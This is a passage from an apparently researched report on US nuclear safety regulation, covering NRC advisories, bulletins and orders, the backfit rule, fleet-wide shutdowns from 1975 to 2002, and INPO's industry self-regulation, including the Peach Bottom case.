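A senior representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, complained that the NRC was using many of the advisories "to establish new requirements without going through the required agency review process". NRC staff answered that the agency's lawyers had reviewed safeguards advisories since at least 2003 to prevent this, and that they knew of no new requirements. The auditors were not persuaded, because one of the advisories with an apparent requirement dated from June 2004, and staff in the security and legal offices had told them that the lawyers did not always see advisories before they went out.

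Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants information from ten or more companies or people must get a clearance number from the Office of Management and Budget and print it on the request. If the number is missing, nobody has to respond. No safeguards advisory sent before mid-May 2005 carried either the number or a statement that the act did not apply. The auditors concluded that licensees had "a basis to ignore requests or suggestions" in the advisories.

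That is slightly too broad, since the act excuses a company only from supplying information, and licensees were already free to decline the requested actions. But the NRC can normally insist only on an answer to a request, and by leaving off a number the agency had put even that in doubt. The auditors did not report that any licensee had refused. After the attacks, plants had their own reasons to cooperate, so the defect may have made little practical difference, though it would have mattered if a company had wanted to resist.

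Managers defended the advisories as faster, saying a normal notice took at least several months. The auditors gave counterexamples. After workers found the cavity in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid in March 2002, the NRC sent an information notice in 5 days and a bulletin in 11. In 1992 it issued a bulletin on a radiation overdose one day after learning of a second failure of the same kind. The formal process can therefore be quick when senior people push it, but staff insisted that such speed was "not typical", and the bulletin on the Byron power failure, which took almost six months, suggests they were right. Even 11 days could be too long for a warning about an attack that might come within days.

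The NRC eventually brought the advisories into the formal programme and limited their power. Under its 2009 directive, the agency may use a security advisory to recommend voluntary measures, but not to imply a new requirement, reinterpret an old one, or demand information or action. The agency's lawyers must agree to each advisory. This seems sensible, because the security office can still warn plants quickly, but must use an order if it wants more than voluntary cooperation, as it had already done ten times during the period the auditors examined.

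### After Fukushima

The NRC took nearly every step in turn after the Fukushima accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The same month, the NRC sent American licensees an information notice that described the event without asking them to do anything.

On 11 May the NRC issued Bulletin 2011-01, which covered the equipment and plans it had required since the 2001 attacks for keeping fuel cool after an explosion or fire has wrecked much of a plant. According to an NRC account of its response, licensees had until 10 June to confirm that the equipment was in place and available. They also had to describe how they maintained and tested the equipment they relied on, how they revised their plans when the plant changed, and how they kept up arrangements with local emergency services. The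 NRC (2011) told the press that plant management must guarantee the answers under oath.

The NRC (2011) explained in the Federal Register that the bulletin's purposes were to verify compliance with an existing rule and to find out whether the agency needed to do more. The bulletin did not require plants to buy new equipment, such as pumps. This helps to explain how the NRC could issue it two months after the accident, since staff could ask whether plants had the protection already required before deciding what new protection they needed. Working through the answers took longer, and the NRC's *Closure of Bulletin 2011-01, "Mitigating Strategies"* (2012) has a final update dated 31 August 2012.

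The NRC imposed the new duties on licensees a year after the accident. An NRC task force reported in July 2011, and staff then ranked its recommendations. In December Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to make licensees re-evaluate earthquakes, floods and other external hazards at their sites. In February 2012 the executive director for operations sent the commissioners the staff's plan, *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned* (Borchardt 2012), which set out three orders and a set of demands for information under section 50.54(f). In March the NRC issued the orders and sent the demands as letters.

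The letters and the orders did different jobs. The letters were to make licensees work out again how severe an earthquake or flood their site might face, including floods from heavy local rain, failed dams and storm surges. The answers would differ from site to site, and the NRC needed them before it could decide whether a particular plant had to change. For the orders, staff thought that they already knew enough from Fukushima to say what plants needed:

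- Every plant would need strategies for keeping its fuel cool if it lost all alternating-current power and its normal source of cooling water together, and for doing so at several reactors at once.
- Boiling water reactors with two older types of containment, Mark I and Mark II, would need reliable vents. Operators at Fukushima had been unable to work theirs, which hampered their efforts to cool the core.
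- Every plant would need better instruments in its spent fuel pools. Responders in Japan could not tell how much water was in a pool and feared that it had boiled dry.

For all of these orders, the staff proposed to redefine what level of protection counts as adequate rather than rely on the cost test. In the same paper, they wrote that existing requirements already provided adequate protection and that a catastrophic event at an American plant remained very unlikely. These positions are consistent under the backfit rule, because the NRC can raise the minimum without admitting that plants had been below the old one. Redefining adequate protection was also convenient, because the low probability the staff had just described would have made the benefits look small in a cost-benefit analysis.

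Borchardt proposed making the orders effective immediately, but plants would have years to comply. The staff would write guidance by August 2012. Licensees would submit their plans by 28 February 2013 and report progress every six months after that. They would have to finish within two refuelling outages of submitting the plan or by the end of 2016, whichever came first. The last plants could therefore comply almost six years after the accident.

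Licensees kept some choice about how to comply. In December 2011 the industry had proposed FLEX, which relied on portable pumps and generators, several sources of power and water, and regional support centres. NRC staff expected many parts of it to satisfy the first order. The backfit rule also ordinarily lets a licensee choose among the methods that would bring its plant up to an adequate level of protection.

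The final step was a rule. According to the Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors*, the rule is broader than the orders on vents and mitigation strategies, and ends them once its own requirements are in place. A rule suits a lesson that the NRC wants to keep better than an order does, because an order binds only the licensees it names, while a rule also covers companies that get a licence later.

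### Does the backfit rule slow safety down?

The NRC argues in its backfitting guidance that the rule brings "discipline, predictability, and optimal use of NRC and licensee resources". A company that built a plant to one set of requirements needs some assurance that they won't keep changing. The rule can also be defended on safety grounds, because each modification takes up the time of engineers who could be fixing something else, may expose workers to radiation, and can make a plant harder to operate. The rule also protects against staff creating requirements by letter without anybody checking whether they make sense, a problem the security advisories illustrate.

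The case against the test starts with the difficulty of measuring the benefits of preventing a rare accident. Suppose a modification costs $20 million at a plant with 20 years left to run, and an accident would do $100 billion of damage. If the modification reduces the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in a million, it prevents $2 million of expected damage and fails the test. If the reduction is 1 in 100,000, it prevents $20 million and breaks even. Estimates of these probabilities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, while the licensee knows its installation and downtime costs fairly well. The test therefore tends to favour leaving plants alone until an accident somewhere changes the estimates.

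The backfit rule also requires an analysis only from staff who want to require a change. Because they must write the analysis and take it through review, some may make a request instead, or do nothing.

Fukushima only partly supports the critics. The cost test cannot have delayed the 2012 orders, because the staff's proposal avoided it. The agency seems to have spent most of the year working out what to require, including in more than a dozen public meetings, and it would have had to do much of that work under any procedure. But the exception used to avoid the test depends on the commissioners being willing to redefine adequate safety, and here they did so only after three cores had melted in another country and Congress had passed a law. The case for using the exception would be much weaker after a warning on the scale of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, where the crew recovered and nobody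 was hurt.

The cost test does not apply to changes that the NRC imposed before 21 October 1985, so the changes it made in the first years after Three Mile Island did not have to pass it. If the rule has a larger drawback, it is probably that staff never proposed some improvements because they expected them to fail the test. Nobody can count these improvements from the public record, since an idea that staff drop early may leave no document.

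Current policy is more likely to make changes harder to impose than easier. Executive Order 14300, which prompted the NRC's current reforms, also directed the agency to set stringent thresholds for changes to a reactor's design during construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to amend Part 50, which contains both the backfit rule and the power to demand sworn answers. As of the middle of that month, the backfit rule had not changed since July 2024.

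## When one plant's finding has stopped other plants

A reactor usually shuts down because something at its own plant has broken, and it stays shut down until the owner fixes it. A fleet-wide stop shuts down plants where nothing has gone wrong yet, because the regulator suspects they share a fault found elsewhere. It usually covers only the reactors with the suspect pipe, design or calculation, not every reactor in the country.

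Official records confirm three American examples from the 1970s, although the number of reactors in the first rests on weak evidence.

| | Early 1975 | March 1979 | May 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Dresden 2, Illinois | An error in earthquake calculations, discovered through Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania | The accident at Three Mile Island |
| Reactors covered | Perhaps 23 | 5 | 7 |
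| Legal instrument | Bulletin | Orders to show cause, effective immediately | Orders confirming agreements with the owners |
| Deadline | 20 days to finish inspections | 48 hours to shut down | Orders took effect on issue, 7 to 17 May |
| Length of stop | Perhaps one to two weeks each | About ten weeks to more than five months | Up to about two months |
| Condition for restart | None stated beyond the inspection | Recalculate with a correct program and fix whatever fails | Complete short-term safety changes |

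### Cracked pipes in 1974 and 1975

The 1975 stop followed a similar one in 1974. That September, cracks turned up in the pipes of three boiling water reactors within ten days. The Atomic Energy Commission then ordered 21 of the country's 50 commercial reactors to close within 60 days for inspection, according to a New York Times report summarised in *News stories from Saturday September 21, 1974* (1974). A local press report, Ann Arbor District Library's *21 Nuke Plants Closed*, says that at least three of the 21 had cracks and that the agency wanted to examine 18 similar plants.

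Both reports use the word "ordered", but the document was probably a bulletin. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Cracking in Boiling Water Reactor Piping* (1975) lists a bulletin dated 18 September 1974 and describes it as a request to examine welds in the bypass piping, four-inch pipes connected to the main circulation line.

By the end of January 1975, leaks or cracks had appeared at Quad Cities, Peach Bottom, Monticello and Millstone, some in welds that had passed an ultrasonic examination two or three months before. The committee thought this was typical of stress corrosion, in which a crack may take months or years to start but then grows quickly. A plant could therefore shut down, find no cracks in its pipes, and still have a serious one a few months later.

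On 28 January 1975 the owner of Dresden 2 telephoned the NRC to report that workers had removed insulation from the piping of the core spray system, which sprays water onto the fuel in an emergency, and seen moisture seeping from five cracks. Two days later NRC's *Bulletin 75-01* (1975) gave the owners of every operating boiling water reactor 20 days to examine its core spray welds and a sample of welds in other systems. Owners had to telephone with a schedule within 72 hours and report the results within 24 hours of finishing.

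Workers cannot examine pipes next to the reactor vessel while the reactor is running, so any running reactor had to shut down to meet the inspection deadline, although the bulletin does not mention shutting down. The inspections "resulted in shutdown of certain nuclear powerplants", according to the full title of the record of a congressional hearing held six days after the bulletin (U.S. Congress, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission action requiring safety inspections*, 1975).

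The number of plants that stopped is less certain. The figure of 23 comes from Devanney's opinion blog post *a 50 million dollar hairline crack*, which estimates that each plant lost one to two weeks and that together they lost about 5 billion kilowatt-hours. The post gets some details wrong, such as describing a single crack that did not leak when the bulletin describes five that did. Still, 23 is plausible because it is close to the 21 reactors of the previous autumn.

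The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the NRC's actions necessary but saw "no cause for immediate alarm". Even a complete break in one of these pipes should not have overheated the fuel to an unacceptable degree. The committee was less sure about larger pipes. It had evidence that they were less prone to cracking but could not quantify the risk, and it valued the inspections for showing how big the problem was. On this account, the NRC closed the plants mainly to gather information, which is a lower threshold for closure than immediate danger.

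The committee also wrote that the bulletin "required" the inspections, which a bulletin could not do today.

### An addition error, March 1979

The next shutdown began with some valves that weighed more than the manufacturer's drawings showed. Stone & Webster, which had designed much of the Beaver Valley plant, rechecked the plant's pipes using the correct weights. At some points in the pipes, the firm's current computer program predicted much higher earthquake stresses than the program it had used during construction.

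The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains why. An earthquake shakes a plant sideways and up and down at the same time, and both motions load the pipes. The old program calculated the two loads separately and added them with their signs, so one could cancel the other. If the sideways motion puts a load of +10 on a pipe and the vertical motion puts −8 on it, the old program gives a total of 2. But both motions keep reversing, so at some moments the two loads may act in the same direction and total 18. The newer programs take the square root of the sum of the squares, √(10² + 8²), which is about 12.8. In this example the old program understates the load by a factor of at least six.

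The regulator had published guidance on the correct methods in December 1974 but had not checked whether older plants met it, as the NRC acknowledged in *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*. According to the chronology in that document, the error took more than four months to come to light.

Beaver Valley's owner, Duquesne Light, first reported overstressed pipes in October 1978. In early December it told the NRC it had completed the corrective action. An NRC inspector kept asking questions, talked to Stone & Webster, and in January sent headquarters a memorandum asking why the two programs disagreed. In early February his office discovered that nobody had formally passed the question to the reactor office. On 1 March the NRC asked to see a computer run, but Stone & Webster had a policy against supplying such proprietary data, so the NRC and the company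 arranged to meet on 8 March. NRC staff went into the meeting believing that both programs were acceptable, and there they learned how the old one added its loads.

The NRC then asked Stone & Webster whether other plants had the same problem. The firm replied that it had used the same revision of the same program for the two Surry reactors in Virginia, and the faulty routine for FitzPatrick in New York and for Maine Yankee. The finding applied to any plant whose designers had used a particular piece of software. NRC staff spent the weekend in the firm's offices going through the designs. On 13 March, five days after the meeting, Harold Denton, the director of the reactor office, issued orders covering all five reactors.

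An order to show cause requires a licensee to explain why the NRC should not impose a requirement. Denton made these orders effective immediately, so the owners had to shut down before contesting them. In the Surry orders, the NRC gave the owner 48 hours to bring Unit 1 to cold shutdown and 20 days to answer under oath or ask for a hearing. The reactors had to stay shut down until the owner had recalculated the affected safety piping with a correct program and fixed anything that did not meet the engineering code.

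The orders took at most three running reactors off the grid, although the usual count is five. Surry 2 was already out of service for repairs, and Beaver Valley's owner had suspended operation on 9 March. Under the orders, the owners of those two reactors could no longer decide when to restart them.

The NRC told the rest of the industry ten days later, in the information notice. This reversed the usual sequence, in which the agency informs everyone first and issues an order only if it has to.

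The plants also took longer to reopen than expected. An Associated Press story in the Fort Myers News-Press, *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), suggested that the shutdown would last about a month. The NRC released Maine Yankee on 24 May, after it turned out that the error affected only 19 of its pipes, but did not release FitzPatrick until 14 August or Surry 1 until 22 August. The NRC checked the owners' new calculations by having Brookhaven National Laboratory solve a set of test problems and a sample problem from each plant, then comparing the answers. NRC staff also read parts of the programs' code.

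Replacement power cost between $160,000 a day at Beaver Valley, where the owner could burn coal, and $450,000 a day at Maine Yankee, which depended on oil. At FitzPatrick it cost about $330,000 a day, or roughly $50 million over the five months.

The stop might have failed a strict cost test. Denton told Congress that each site had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an earthquake stronger than its plant was designed for. On the pessimistic assumption that every such earthquake would have caused a $100 billion accident, running FitzPatrick for those five months would have carried an expected loss of between $4 million and $42 million, less than the cost of replacement power. This comparison leaves out weaker earthquakes, which mattered because of the error. At Beaver Valley, the NRC thought that about 5 percent of the loads might have exceeded their limits in shaking less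 than half as strong as the design earthquake, although a pipe does not necessarily break when its load exceeds a design limit.

But Denton did not apply a cost test. The orders relied on adequate protection of public health and safety. According to the Associated Press story, the NRC was not allowed to consider the economic effects of its safety actions. The staff mainly worried that a single earthquake could break a cooling pipe and also disable the emergency systems meant to cope with the break.

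By October 1979 the NRC had found the same method of addition in the calculations for 20 other licensed reactors, but it had not ordered any of them to close over it. At most of them the method affected only a few systems. The error was extensive at the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina, and their owner shut them down voluntarily.

The NRC was still "troubled by the length of time" that the discovery took. In May it carried out a special inspection to see whether anyone had broken Part 21, the rule on reporting defects.

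### Forty days after Three Mile Island

Time's *Five Eastern nuclear plants are turned off for safety checks* presented the March shutdowns as reassurance for people who had just seen *The China Syndrome*, a film in which a nuclear company easily outwits its regulator. Fifteen days after the shutdown orders, an accident badly damaged the core of Three Mile Island's second unit.

On 1 April, four days after the accident, the NRC sent the owners of similar plants a bulletin, *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), that described the event and asked for certain actions. But it did not require the seven other working reactors with the same Babcock & Wilcox design, including Davis-Besse, to shut down.

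The Union of Concerned Scientists urged the commissioners on 25 April to shut all of these plants at once and keep them shut until someone understood the accident. But as Time's *Nixing Nukes* pointed out, most of the plants had relatively good safety records, and demand for electricity would soon reach its summer peak.

The first orders came on 7 May, forty days after the accident. *Affirmation Session 79-11* (Chilk, 1979) records that the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve them for Rancho Seco in California and the three Oconee reactors in South Carolina. Unlike the March orders, these confirmed changes the owners had already agreed to make. The changes were meant to help the plants cope with feedwater transients, which are disturbances in the flow of water to the steam generators. A loss of this flow had started the accident.

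By 17 May the NRC had issued orders for all seven reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned for the immediate shutdown of Oconee 1 and 2 after the orders came out, so it seems that not all seven had to close on the day of their order.

The NRC told Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi in a letter that it was mindful of the economic hardship and had tried to avoid unnecessary delay. It let the reactors restart once they had completed the short-term changes, and left the longer-term ones for later. Arkansas Unit 1 got permission on 14 June and the last reactor on 6 July, before the usual summer peak. One commissioner, Peter Bradford, voted for the first orders but would have preferred to require a further decision by the commissioners before each restart. The NRC ordered the undamaged first unit at Three Mile Island, however, to stay shut until after a public hearing, and it did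 not run again until 1985.

Senator Gary Hart asked why the NRC had closed five plants within days over a hypothetical earthquake but let some Babcock & Wilcox plants keep running after a real accident. The NRC answered that it had considered the earthquake risk at least as high as the risk of a repeat accident. One earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the protection against it, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island had needed several things to go wrong in a particular order. The agency judged a repeat unlikely within a few weeks, especially since operators now knew what to look for and the plants had changed the pressure settings that made the relief valve likely to open.

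This answer is only partly convincing. The valve had stuck open, and operators had interfered with the emergency pumps, at two plants of this type within eighteen months. At that rate, the chance of another such event somewhere in any forty-day period was about one in seven, far higher than the chance of a severe earthquake. The NRC's strongest argument is therefore that the warning had changed what operators would do. If so, the bulletin of 1 April provided much of the safety benefit of a shutdown at far lower cost. It could do this because operators could avoid the decisive mistake once they knew about it, whereas a warning could not have strengthened the pipes at Surry.

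### Refusals in 1983

The cracking problem returned eight years after the Dresden bulletin, in bigger pipes. In 1975 the advisory committee had been somewhat reassured by the belief that large pipes were less likely to crack. In July 1983 the commissioners ordered five reactors to shut within 30 days for inspection. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes* reports that NRC experts had told them at least 11 other reactors had potentially dangerous cracks. *N-reactors must close*, a report by the news agency NZPA, adds that some of the cracks ran all the way around pipes 50 centimetres across and halfway through the metal.

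NZPA also quotes an anonymous source who said the NRC had repeatedly asked the five owners to shut down voluntarily and all had refused, which would make the order a last resort.

Headlines indexed in the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card* report that the NRC decided on 15 July to shut a Brunswick reactor and backed off a day later. By mid-August an official was considering a new order for the plant. The headlines do not give the reasons, but they suggest that an owner could still bargain after the commissioners had voted.

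### Davis-Besse and the order that stayed in a drawer

The Davis-Besse corrosion case of 2001 and 2002 is the best-known example of the NRC preparing to shut down a plant because of a finding at another plant and then deciding not to.

Early in 2001, workers at Oconee found cracks running around some of the nozzles in a reactor's lid. The nozzles are metal tubes through which the control rod drives pass into the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole. Davis-Besse had a reactor from the same manufacturer, with nozzles of the same alloy.

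In August the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the owners of all pressurized water reactors. The NRC asked the owners of the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001, or to explain why it would be safe to wait. As with any bulletin, the owners had to answer under oath.

FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff were not satisfied with its reasons and drafted an order that would have shut the plant down by the end of December. They never issued the order, and instead accepted a compromise that let the reactor run until 16 February. FirstEnergy also promised temporary precautions, such as running the reactor slightly cooler to slow any cracking.

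In early March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle discovered a deep cavity in the lid beside it. Water leaking through the crack had left boric acid on the steel, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of it. Grist reported that only a stainless steel liner three-eighths of an inch thick was left to hold back water at more than 2,200 pounds per square inch. The liner was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold that pressure alone. According to the NRC, the plant's emergency systems would have cooled the reactor if the liner had burst.

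In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General reported on why the order had stayed in draft. He concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had substantially influenced the staff's decision. He also thought the staff had in effect demanded proof of a safety problem before acting, when they should have asked whether they still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

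The second criticism matters more for any fleet-wide stop. A regulator that acts on a finding from another site will rarely have proof about the plant it wants to close, because it wants to close the plant to do the inspection that would provide that proof. In March 1979 Denton put the burden of proof on the owners, who had to show that their pipes were strong enough before they could restart. In 2001 the burden seems to have shifted to the NRC's own staff.

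The agency disputed the Inspector General's account. Its chairman, Richard Meserve, defended the staff, who said they had decided on safety grounds. They had estimated that running for a few more weeks added only a small risk, and they had got FirstEnergy to shut down six weeks earlier than it wanted. They were judging the danger from cracked nozzles and did not know about the cavity.

Some of this is fair, because the staff could not have weighed a hole they didn't know existed, and an order would have brought the discovery forward by only about seven weeks. But their risk estimate covered only the kind of failure they had in mind, and it relied partly on what FirstEnergy told them about past inspections of the lid. Much of that was wrong. The NRC proposed a fine of more than $5 million in 2005. The following year FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that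 the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Relying on sworn answers costs less than shutting down a plant, but they are a poor substitute for an inspection when the company has a reason to mislead the regulator.

In its report of 30 September 2002, the NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse had been preventable, and that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant operating experience. In 1988 the NRC had sent the owners of pressurized water reactors a generic letter about boric acid corroding steel. Davis-Besse had a programme for dealing with boric acid leaks but did not carry it out properly. In its 2005 audit, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General counted the task force's report among several reviews that had found weaknesses in the agency's system of notices.

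The cavity did not lead to a fleet-wide shutdown. In the first eleven days, the NRC responded with an information notice and Bulletin 2002-01. Grist wrote that the agency had "ordered" the operators of nearly 70 plants to report on whether their reactors were safe to keep running. That order was apparently the bulletin, which the plants could answer without shutting down.

That seems lenient compared with 1975, when five small cracks at Dresden led to plant closures across the country, because the hole in the lid was a much more serious defect. The most likely explanation is that the owners already had some of the evidence. Boric acid leaves visible deposits, and many owners had recently looked at their reactors' lids because of the 2001 bulletin, so those with good records could use them to rule out a large cavity. But the NRC again had to trust the records, which was a weakness.

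In February 2003, eleven months after the discovery, the NRC issued a binding order requiring the owners of all pressurized water reactors to inspect their lids and nozzles, on a schedule based on how susceptible each plant was to cracking. Owners could generally do this during normal refuelling shutdowns, so the order did not close the fleet. Davis-Besse restarted with a replacement lid in March 2004, after two years out of service.

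## How INPO shares events and gets its members to act

After workers found the cavity in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid, the NRC used its legal powers to make other owners inspect theirs. INPO is a private company and cannot fine or close a plant. But in 2003 it began sending teams to pressurized water reactors to examine how they dealt with boric acid leaks and the resulting corrosion, and the owners let the teams in.

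INPO describes its methods in a part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the United States prepared for other countries to review under an international treaty. When INPO finished its part in January 2025, it had 22 members, including every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. It had about 375 staff, some on loan from utilities, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. INPO describes its procedures in detail, but it presents its own work favourably and names no company that resisted.

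### From an event to a report

A plant that has had an event enters it in INPO's database, the Industry Reporting and Information System. The deadline depends on the event's priority:

- For prompt reporting, the plant files a tentative record within six business days of discovering the event.
- For early reporting, it files a tentative record within 30 days of the discovery, or within 10 days after the end of that month.
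- For normal reporting, it files a complete and final record within 90 days.

When the plant sends the record to INPO, other members can see it too, so an engineer elsewhere can read about the event before anyone has decided how important it is. Even the prompt deadline allows a few days, while the NRC's telephone rule allows only hours. INPO can wait longer because it isn't managing an emergency, and the extra time lets the plant find out what happened.

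INPO's analysts then screen the event, tag it by subject, and judge how significant it is and whether it applies to other plants. In his interview with the American Nuclear Society, INPO's Jeff Place said that AI now assigns some of the tags, which helps staff follow trends. INPO's account includes no numerical screening criteria like the NRC's.

If the lesson applies broadly, INPO may send its members an event report at one of four levels.

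| Level | What the report contains | What members owe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommended actions after significant events, an adverse trend or a critically important issue | They must evaluate the recommendations and take appropriate action |
| 2 | Recommended actions on a concern that applies broadly and matters for safety or reliability, even if no significant event has happened | The same as for Level 1 |
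| 3 | Notice of important events and their lessons, without recommendations | They should review it and act as appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of trends or other industry-wide problems, without recommendations | The same as for Level 3 |

INPO calls compliance with Level 1 and 2 reports "mandatory", and its chief executive releases them as standards for the whole industry. A plant must take "appropriate" action, but it still has some room to decide how a recommendation fits its own equipment.

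A Level 1 report can describe an event and require action in the same document, which none of the NRC's notices can do. The backfit test limits only the government, so INPO can require action from every member without first showing that the benefit justifies the cost. INPO writes its standards with help from the industry but doesn't adjust them for a particular utility's constraints, such as its labour agreements. It expects the utility to remove any obstacle.

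INPO can also start with a mild response and strengthen it later. In 2017 and 2018 it sent small teams to plants where fuel rods had recently failed, to find out why. In mid-2018 it sent members a report on the causes and on what had worked to prevent them. In 2019 it issued a Level 2 report that set a new standard for eliminating failures caused by debris. The process took about two years, which is not fast, but it led from problems at a few plants to a standard that every plant had to meet.

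INPO's older series included significant operating experience reports, which only members can read. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) still uses the name and says publicly that its versions identify the main causes of significant events, or of trends in them, and make recommendations that members are expected to implement. WANO's "significant event reports" are advisory, so members review the lessons and act where they apply. INPO's two upper levels differ from its two lower levels in much the same way.

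WANO also produces just-in-time reports, which are briefing sheets for workers about to start a task, with lessons from other plants and questions to discuss. They are meant to get lessons to the people at the controls, whom the warnings before Three Mile Island never reached. INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta and exchanges event information with the rest of WANO. In recent years, American export controls have reduced what INPO can send abroad.

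### What makes members comply

INPO checks whether plants have acted on its reports. A team visits each plant about every two years. Full WANO peer reviews, usually with 18 to 25 experts, alternate with INPO visits, which may use much smaller teams if the plant is doing well. The visitors judge whether the plant's response to Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations has worked, and they watch operating crews deal with simulated emergencies. Many of the visitors work at other plants, so they know the work and can take what they learn back with them. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

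After a visit, INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person. (At least in the 1980s, 5 was the worst.) It also evaluates the utility's head office every six years, because plant managers depend on it for money and support.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must then attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain to their peers what is wrong and how they will fix it. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," said Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about its coal plants.

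INPO pays the most attention to the plants that worry it most. It assigns every plant to a category, ranging from routine monitoring to full monitoring, with a "special focus" group for the worst cases, which it can require to follow a recovery plan. Just under 70 percent of plants were in the lightest category in January 2026, according to Place, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. If a member doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

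Suspension could be costly, though it sounds milder than losing a licence, because other institutions rely on INPO's judgement. Members that insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have told INPO to give the insurer their evaluation reports. The insurer checks these for problems that could affect whether it will cover a plant. The results also affect what members pay, so a poor evaluation costs a member money even if nothing goes wrong at the plant.

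INPO's judgement comes closest to having legal force in training. The NRC requires plants to train their workers properly, and accepts accreditation through INPO's training academy as a way to meet the rule. An accrediting board reviews each programme every six years and can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Five board members sit on each case, and three must come from outside the utilities. Place described accreditation as the only INPO activity directly tied to NRC regulation.

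### Why competitors police one another

INPO can apply pressure in these ways, but the companies created it and could weaken it. One reason they haven't, according to Joseph Rees in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is that an accident at any plant can turn the public and the government against every plant, so all the companies depend on the one that operates worst. Each company therefore has good reason to care how the others run their reactors, and to accept inspection in return. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation" and argues that it made self-regulation far more effective than most people would expect.

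The companies need an organisation for this as well as a common interest. Suppose an improvement would cost one utility $10 million, and would reduce its expected losses from an accident by $4 million and those of each of INPO's 21 other members by $1 million. The utility would lose $6 million overall, so it might not make the improvement. But the improvement is worth $25 million to the industry, and the other 21 companies have good reason to insist on it.

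Federal law makes some of this dependence financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, each plant carries its own insurance. If the claims from an accident exceed that insurance, the owners of all the country's large power reactors must contribute to a common fund, up to a limit for each reactor.

The political damage from an accident is probably the larger incentive, since it has no such limit. Camacho points out that the Fukushima accident halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to abandon it. No American company could have prevented that accident by running its own plants well.

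Rees convincingly explains why the better companies would push the worst one, but it is less clear that the worst one will respond. A badly run company often doesn't think it is badly run, and INPO had such a case within a few years of its creation.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history of its troubles in a letter dated 11 January 1988 to a committee of the company's board. He marked the letter private and confidential but asked the company to let the NRC's leaders read it, and a copy is now in the NRC's public files.

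In December 1984 an INPO team found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining. Many of the problems were old, and managers were unwilling to confront people about poor work. INPO sent the next team early, in December 1985, and then gave the plant a 5, the lowest INPO rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". When the company's managers reacted defensively, he wrote again.

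In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the plant's control rods. Similar events had already happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them. INPO existed to prevent this sort of failure, and in April Pate went to Philadelphia to raise it privately with the company's two top executives.

The NRC was not making much progress either. In June 1986 it criticised the plant's management in a formal assessment, and its top staff official wrote to the chief executive about his concern. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive in November. INPO had evaluated the plant again in October and found some improvement, so it raised the rating to 4.

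On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* (1987) reports that the agency, acting on a tip, had found night-shift operators sleeping on duty. This had been going on for at least five months, so it began before INPO told the company about its better rating on 12 November. Operators had also left the control room area unattended at times and played video games, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) by Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations.

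The tip came from General Electric engineers whom the company had placed on each shift to make the operators more professional. They had told the company's managers first, without success. INPO and the NRC had both correctly identified weak management, but neither had caught the crews asleep. Evaluators visit for a week or two, and people behave differently when they know they are being watched.

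INPO pressed harder after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because head office had not changed. INPO rated the plant 5 again after an evaluation in September. When its team presented the results of a visit to head office in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

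In December the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation, but it relented when Pate insisted. The records described worse behaviour than the company had admitted to INPO or the panel, including an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate's letter of January 1988 went over the chief executive's head. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but put overall responsibility on head office, where nobody seemed to have been held to account. He wrote that neither moving the same managers into new positions nor hiring a single outsider to lead them would help. He asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the NRC and the other utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom, which would give everyone with influence over the company the same information.

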